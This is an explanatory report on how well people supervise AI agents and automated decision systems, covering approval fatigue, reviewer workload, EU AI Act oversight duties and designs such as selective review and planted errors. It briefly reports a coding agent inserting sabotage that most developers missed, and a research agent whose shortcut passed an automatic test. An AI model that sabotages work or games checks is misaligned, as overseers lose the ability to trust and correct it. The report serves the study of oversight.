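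Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user turns this off. Anthropic found that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They had moved from approving each action (management by consent) towards stepping in only when needed (management by exception), which takes less attention per agent and so lets one person supervise more agents.

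Anthropic reads the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring actively. They may be, but interruptions show only the problems that people noticed. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted, mostly because they reviewed the code too little. If people supervise one agent this loosely, they can properly supervise fewer agents than they can run that way.

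Agents still need a lot of correction. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of their prompts. Users who left all the coding to the agent objected at the same rate.

### What people do while an agent works

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced users of coding agents at Microsoft's research arm. These developers said they spent 45 per cent of their coding time running several agents at once, almost as much as they spent running one. Eight of them usually ran three. The developers started extra agents mainly because they were waiting for something, such as another agent or a test.

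One developer compared working with AI agents to an old joke about programmers who do nothing while their code compiles. With five or six agents running, the developer was almost always answering their questions or redirecting them, and said it was like "full-time coding again". All 14 developers described extra work in coordinating and monitoring the agents. One had forgotten what the first agent was supposed to do by the time they got back to it. Another found that when agents worked on overlapping parts of a project, sorting out the differences took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

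Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans which tasks can run side by side and shows which agents need help. Sixteen developers spent 20 minutes on a set of six small programming tasks with the tool and 20 minutes on another set without it. They finished an average of 5.7 tasks with the tool and 4.2 without it, and said keeping track of the agents took less effort with it. With the tool, they also ran more agents at once, peaking at 3.3 compared with 2.3, and said they could comfortably supervise 4.0 in future, compared with 2.6.

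The developers therefore used some of the saving to run an extra agent and kept some as relief. This result is more favorable to the fifth premise than the interviews were, but the experiment left out much of the supervision, since nobody had to review the code or merge it into the project. The developers also did not feel significantly more in control with the tool. In a real job, the extra agent would have added code for someone to review.

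### When the job grows

People also fill gaps other than waiting time. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with 200 employees for eight months. Ye observed people at work and interviewed more than 40 of them. She told Laura Counts, a writer for the university's business school, that generative AI had intensified the work instead of reducing it.

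People took on tasks they would once have left to a colleague or never attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so the pauses in the day disappeared. They kept several pieces of work going at once, with AI running in the background while they reviewed code or sat in meetings. Often nobody had asked them to do more. Ye warns that employers can come to expect the extra output, so that work people first took on out of enthusiasm becomes part of their normal workload.

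Employees spoke of momentum and new abilities while prompting and experimenting, but when they looked back over their work more broadly, some felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. A workload questionnaire after each task would have recorded the enthusiasm but missed the strain, because each task may well have been easier while the number of tasks grew.

Ye and Ranganathan studied one company and described the research while it was still in progress. They had no similar company without AI for comparison, so they can't rule out that people were getting busier for other reasons. The study is better evidence of how saved time gets filled than of how often that happens.

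### A survey with results on both sides

A larger survey of 1,488 full-time US workers, reported in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), found both strain and relief. The researchers came from the University of California, Riverside, and Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a consultancy that advises companies on using AI. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 14 per cent of the workers who used AI reported mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their capacity. People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk.

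The 14 per cent are people who had *ever* felt this, not the share who are tired at any given time. The question also named AI as the cause, so people had no way to say that a demanding project had worn them out and AI happened to be involved. The answers are self-reports from a single point in time, so the survey can't show whether supervising agents caused the fatigue or whether people with the hardest jobs both supervise the most agents and are the most tired.

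The same survey linked AI to lower burnout when it replaced routine or repetitive tasks. Burnout is a chronic state of exhaustion and negative feelings about work, whereas the fatigue in the survey is short-lived, so one person could have less burnout and more fatigue. For example, an office worker might be glad to hand over data entry and still have a headache after an afternoon of judging what four agents produced. The burnout finding has the same weaknesses as the fatigue finding, so there is little reason to believe one and dismiss the other.

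### People who kept the time

In a field experiment by Dillon and colleagues (2025), workers received an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. Johnston and colleagues report that the workers saved a meaningful amount of time, especially on email, but found little evidence of a change in how many tasks they did or which ones. This is stronger evidence about cause and effect than either the survey or the study of one company. The tool did not noticeably enlarge the workers' jobs, but they may have spent the time saved on the same tasks instead of resting.

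The result probably differs from Ye and Ranganathan's partly because of the tools. An assistant that shortens an email saves a few minutes at a time and can't take on a new project, whereas an agent can, which makes new projects easy to start. The setting may also matter, since people at a technology company with broad access to AI may be keener than most to find new uses for it.

Clinicians with AI scribes are another partial exception, since they saw few extra patients. A clinic's appointment book makes it hard to add patients on impulse, whereas a programmer with an idle screen can easily start another task.

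### What the tool does and what the employer does

Whether automation makes a task lighter and whether it makes a job lighter are separate questions. Suppose a team member handles 100 cases a week at 24 minutes each, and automation cuts the time to 18 minutes, including all the checking (the numbers are invented):

| Arrangement | Cases a week | Minutes per case | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
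| By hand | 100 | 24 | 40 |
| Automated, same output | 100 | 18 | 30 |
| Automated, output up by a third | 133 | 18 | 40 |
| Automated, output up by half | 150 | 18 | 45 |

The tool saves a quarter of the time on each case in all three automated arrangements. A researcher who measured only weekly hours could conclude that it saved ten hours, saved nothing or added five, depending on which arrangement the employer chose. The extra output always has value, but that value goes to customers and shareholders unless the employer shares it with workers through higher pay or shorter hours.

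Some employers push workers towards the last row. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (beSpacific, 2026), which reprints the opening of Bedard and colleagues' article, describes firms that reward employees for how much AI output they generate. Meta, for example, counts lines of AI-generated code when it assesses engineers. Such a target discourages people from leaving an agent idle, much as the cash prizes did in Olsen and Wood's races.

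The tool and the target aren't fully independent, though. Ye and Ranganathan's employees expanded their jobs without a target, and the developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed started extra agents because waiting was dull or felt wasteful. Extra work can change the kind of load as well as the amount. The person in the third row still works 40 hours but may spend much more of them checking and switching between cases, with fewer easy stretches.

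To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary the tool and the amount of work independently. NASA did this in its air traffic simulations, where a fifth more aircraft cancelled out the reduction in workload from automating routine tasks. An office study could give agents to some teams and not others, hold output constant in half of each group, and let the rest take on as much work as they liked. Comparing the teams with fixed output would show how the agents change the work, and comparing the two sets of teams with agents would show how much of the saving people lose by choosing to take on more.

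## What the evidence implies for human-in-the-loop designs

An organisation that automates a task can keep a person to approve, correct or stop what the machine does, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, describes the usual hope that decision-support software will ease part of the human workload and, in principle, cut staff costs. Because the reviewer must also be paid, those savings survive only if reviewing costs little and the reviewer has the capacity to do it.

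Suppose a benefits office uses software that makes 2,000 decisions a day, and a proper review takes six minutes (the numbers are invented). Reviewing every decision properly takes 200 hours a day, or about 33 people with six hours of reviewing time each. An office with only five reviewers has 54 seconds per decision, but it can still truthfully say that a person reviews every one.

Between 2014 and 2019, software in Poland's employment offices sorted job seekers into three groups that got different levels of support, and advisers could override it. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to step in. Some managers discouraged or banned overrides, so in practice the advisers could not supervise the software.

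### What EU law asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

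These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

Article 14 contains nothing about reviewers' workload, fatigue, time per case or number of cases. Even the rule for biometric matches sets only how many people must check a match, without setting how long they have. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation using the system must give overseers the competence, training, authority and "necessary support" they need. Support could include enough time, but the organisation can arrange its own resources. The benefits office might argue that five trained reviewers with an override button are enough, and a regulator might reply that nobody can oversee a system effectively in 54 seconds a case. Neither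 could cite a figure in the law to support its position.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a provider can warn overseers about automation bias, but the overseers' employer decides how many cases they get.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also puts some pressure on employers because it restricts decisions that machines make alone. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes European guidelines that treat a decision as solely automated if a person routinely applies the machine's results without any actual influence on them. An employer who saves money through token reviews may therefore lose the legal protection the reviewer was meant to provide.

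### Why people stop reading approval requests

Under management by consent, the person's work grows with the number of actions the machine takes, even if almost all of them are harmless. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an example from OpenAI, where they work. Of 10,000 actions by the company's coding agent, 9,280 stayed within the files and commands it could use freely. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user with a request for approval. A second AI system reviewed them instead, approving 713 and refusing seven. At 20 seconds per request, a person would have needed four hours to review all 720.

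Most people probably don't read permission requests that carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the way people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By Anthropic's own count, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. The Resilient Cyber newsletter article *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 per cent.

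A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99 per cent of the requests it got, so a careful person might approve nearly all of them too. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed, so they do push back on some things, but people often reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous.

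Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more other requests. An automated check refused 89 per cent of the same commands.

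The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers. And Anthropic was arguing for replacing approvals with its own automated check. Even allowing generously for all this, requiring consent gives little protection if six in seven people approve a dangerous command.

Several mechanisms probably contribute. Dangerous requests are rare, as faults are in a vigilance task, so reading a request almost never changes the answer. Each request also interrupts the work that automation was meant to give the person time for, so the two compete for attention. The response is the same click every time, so it easily becomes a habit.

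Users also try to avoid the interruptions. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let it run some commands without asking. Five per cent allowed any command outright, and another 43 per cent had rules that Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found a sizable minority at OpenAI with similarly broad rules. A design that asks for consent too often can therefore get less supervision than one that asks rarely.

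### When a request is worth making

A request for approval is worth the interruption if

p × d × L > t

Asking a person to approve an action is worthwhile only when pdL > t, where p is the chance that the action is bad, d is the chance that the person catches it, L is the time lost if a bad action goes ahead, and t is the time the request takes. Suppose one request in 100 is bad and each takes 20 seconds. If the person always catches a bad action, asking is worthwhile only when the action would take more than 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes, to put right. If the person catches one in seven, the threshold rises to almost four hours. By either threshold, asking is worthwhile before deleting a customer database but usually not before fetching a web page. Asking less often should also raise d, since people have fewer requests to get used to.

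Anthropic made a form of management by exception the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. An automated check examines each action and blocks risky ones, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In ordinary management by exception, a person monitors the system and can veto its actions. The user's workload can fall so far in Claude Code because the automated check does most of this monitoring.

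Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approvals included a serious action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users chose which way to work, so the difference may partly reflect differences in users or tasks. The check also missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

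The figures for the automated check don't show that users' workload fell. Among business customers who had adopted the check, those using it shipped about 25 per cent more code changes. If the check caused the difference, some of the effort it saved went into extra changes, which someone may have to review.

Without a second machine to do the monitoring, management by exception replaces frequent interruptions with a vigilance task. In the nuclear-procedure experiment, students responded faster on a second task under management by exception but experienced more time pressure. On a long, quiet shift, the greater danger is that the person stops watching. The EDPS recounts that the safety driver of an Uber test car was watching television on a phone when the car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

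### Sending only some cases to a person

The benefits office could send reviewers only the decisions its software rates least certain. Suppose there are 200 of these, including 42 of the day's 60 errors. They are harder than average, so each takes ten minutes to review instead of six.

| Arrangement | Decisions reviewed | Time for each | Review hours a day | Wrong decisions among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
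| Proper review of everything | 2,000 | 6 minutes | 200 | 60 |
| Five people reviewing everything | 2,000 | 54 seconds | 30 | 60 |
| Proper review of the 200 least certain | 200 | 10 minutes | 33 | 42 |

Selective review takes a sixth as long as full review, though still slightly more time than the five reviewers have. About one in five of the cases they see is wrong, compared with one in 33 under full review, so they have a reason to stay alert. The Swedish breast-screening trial shows that this kind of sorting can cut the amount of reading without reducing detection.

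The drawback is that nobody sees the 18 wrong decisions about which the software was most confident. The EDPS considers it a flawed assumption that systems will hand unusual cases to a person. A system may not recognise that a case is unusual, or may register high uncertainty but have no mechanism for stopping. One of its examples is Babylon Health's symptom checker, part of a British National Health Service GP service, which failed to detect some serious conditions, such as heart attacks.

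Reviewing a random sample of the remaining decisions helps reveal such failures. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which is voluntary guidance for EU institutions, gives 10 per cent of decision logs as an example. For the 1,800 decisions that nobody reviewed, this would mean checking 180 cases, which would take 18 hours, more than half of the team's time. A 1 per cent sample would take less than two hours, but it would contain an error only about once every five or six days, so it would reveal a sudden breakdown fairly soon but a slow decline rather late.

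Selective review also makes the workload uneven. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) summarises a seminar where a working group considered a person who remotely oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles. The vehicles request help only in critical situations, so each request forces the person to switch from something else. The group wanted vehicles to send their location, the reason for the request and the possible courses of action before the person takes over. That would shorten each interruption, but bad weather could still cause many requests at once. An employer who staffs for the average number of requests will then have too few people.

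### Giving some work back to people

Reviewers who never do the task may lose the skill to judge it, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* applies this argument to AI, with the example of a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. It proposes that reviewers regularly work without the system, as pilots must fly without the autopilot. The article is an opinion piece and does not measure any decline in reviewers' skill, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

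Whether or not that argument holds, manual cases also give the employer decisions by someone who hasn't seen the machine's answer. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. A reviewer's agreement with an answer they have already seen is therefore weak evidence that the machine is right, much weaker than independent agreement. If a benefits decision takes 30 minutes by hand and each of the five reviewers makes one a day, the manual cases take two and a half hours a day in total, or 8 per cent of the reviewers' time.

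An employer could instead return tasks to operators whenever measurements show they have too little to do. Adaptive help improved air traffic control in some experiments, but overload and drowsiness can look alike in the measurements, so an overloaded operator could be given more work. A fixed schedule avoids this risk as long as it keeps manual work out of the busiest hours.

### Planting errors

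The EDPS suggests regularly inserting simulated faults and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. This could help operators stay attentive by making errors less rare, and the feedback may make looking for them seem more worthwhile. In the 1993 complacency experiment, people monitored much better when the machine's reliability varied. Planted errors might have a similar effect, but this is an inference, and the EDPS gives no figures on how much they improve detection.

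Planted cases are easier to justify as a way to measure how many errors reviewers catch. If the benefits office plants ten wrong decisions a day and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the 50 planted in a week, their true detection rate is probably between about 69 and 91 per cent. That range is narrow enough to spot a serious problem in the team, but ten cases per reviewer are too few to tell much about any one person. At ten minutes each, the planted cases take about 100 minutes a day, or nearly 6 per cent of the team's time.

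The planted errors must resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the tests. The office must also keep any planted errors that reviewers miss from reaching the public. Reviewers who see the tests as a trap may reject anything doubtful, so the office needs to count wrong rejections as well as missed errors.

### Breaks, rotation and a limit on cases

The EDPS also suggests rotating operators between tasks so that review does not become a habit, and giving them time to recover after high-stakes or distressing decisions. Since most of the vigilance decrement occurs within about half an hour, breaks should be frequent where people are watching for rare faults. But ten minutes' rest after every half hour of review would take a quarter of the team's time, cutting 30 hours of review to 22.5.

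Under the same checklist, employers should keep operators off other tasks while they are overseeing a system. The complacency experiments support this, because people caught failures very well when monitoring was their only job. But it also leaves the reviewer no capacity for other work, and the employer may have been counting on that capacity.

Finally, the EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift. If a reviewer spends six hours a shift on review and ten minutes on each case, the limit would be 36 cases. This protects the time for every case only if the remaining cases wait for a reviewer. If they go through automatically at the end of the shift, the limit still protects the reviewer, but those cases get no human review.

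Output targets can also undo a limit. Between 2016 and 2019, an Australian government system known as Robodebt matched tax and welfare records and sent people notices of debt. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS, targets for the number of notices issued led many of them to skip a proper review.

Having enough time doesn't guarantee a good review either. In a European Commission study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending (also described by the EDPS), people were no more likely to follow an AI system's fair recommendations than its unfair ones. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Even a rested reviewer with a light caseload needs to know which errors matter and be allowed to act on them.

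### Whether a person can carry the job

Researchers disagree about how much these measures can achieve. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat oversight as a job that an organisation has to assign deliberately, to people with the training, time and authority to do it. Overseers need the right information and a practical way to intervene. They also have to notice signs of a fault in that information and interpret them correctly.

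Gaube and colleagues propose dividing the oversight of AI among several people. In their radiology example, a radiologist corrects individual results, a safety officer looks for trends across many patients, and a committee can restrict the AI to certain groups. The radiologist then doesn't have to notice a slow decline that can't be seen in any single scan. The researchers tried their framework on four uses of AI, including hiring, where writing down everyone's role exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave the job to the other. This was a planning exercise, so it doesn't show whether overseers would catch more errors or how heavy their workload would be.

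*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues that users of AI agents can't carry the burden that a human-in-the-loop design puts on them. Passi and Singh studied a biology laboratory testing agents on research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the group. By chance, that fly was close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic test. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

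Reviewing an agent's steps can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents worked out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Builders tend to give users a pause button or a request for approval because that is easier than giving them a usable account of what the agent did. Passi and Singh object that users then take the blame for failures they could not have seen coming.

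The two positions overlap. Passi and Singh also want employers to provide dedicated time, training and staff. Gaube and colleagues accept that people are badly suited to long passive monitoring, and that overseeing many cooperating agents in real time may be infeasible. The main question is whether any of the saving remains after a proper review. Some can when the reviewer already knows the case and the output is quick to check, as with a doctor's visit notes. For an agent's long record of actions, Passi and Singh have the stronger argument at present. Their cases come from one laboratory and don't show how often such failures occur, but Anthropic's experiment suggests that people also miss much more obvious dangers.

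Another advantage of making oversight a job is that its cost appears on the payroll, so the employer can compare it with the labour the system saves. The EDPS thinks a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be in use until it is fixed.

### What to measure before claiming that workload fell

An organisation should compare the work with and without the system at the same output and quality, and measure:

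- **Total hours**, including reviews, repairs and the work that missed errors create for other people.
- **The share of planted errors caught**, early and late in a shift, against a minimum chosen beforehand.
- **Cases per reviewer and minutes per case** in the busiest hour as well as on average.
- **Felt workload, spare capacity and sleepiness**, including near the end of the shift.
- **Errors in a random sample** of the cases that no person reviewed.
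- **Where the saved time went**, including any rise in targets or working hours.
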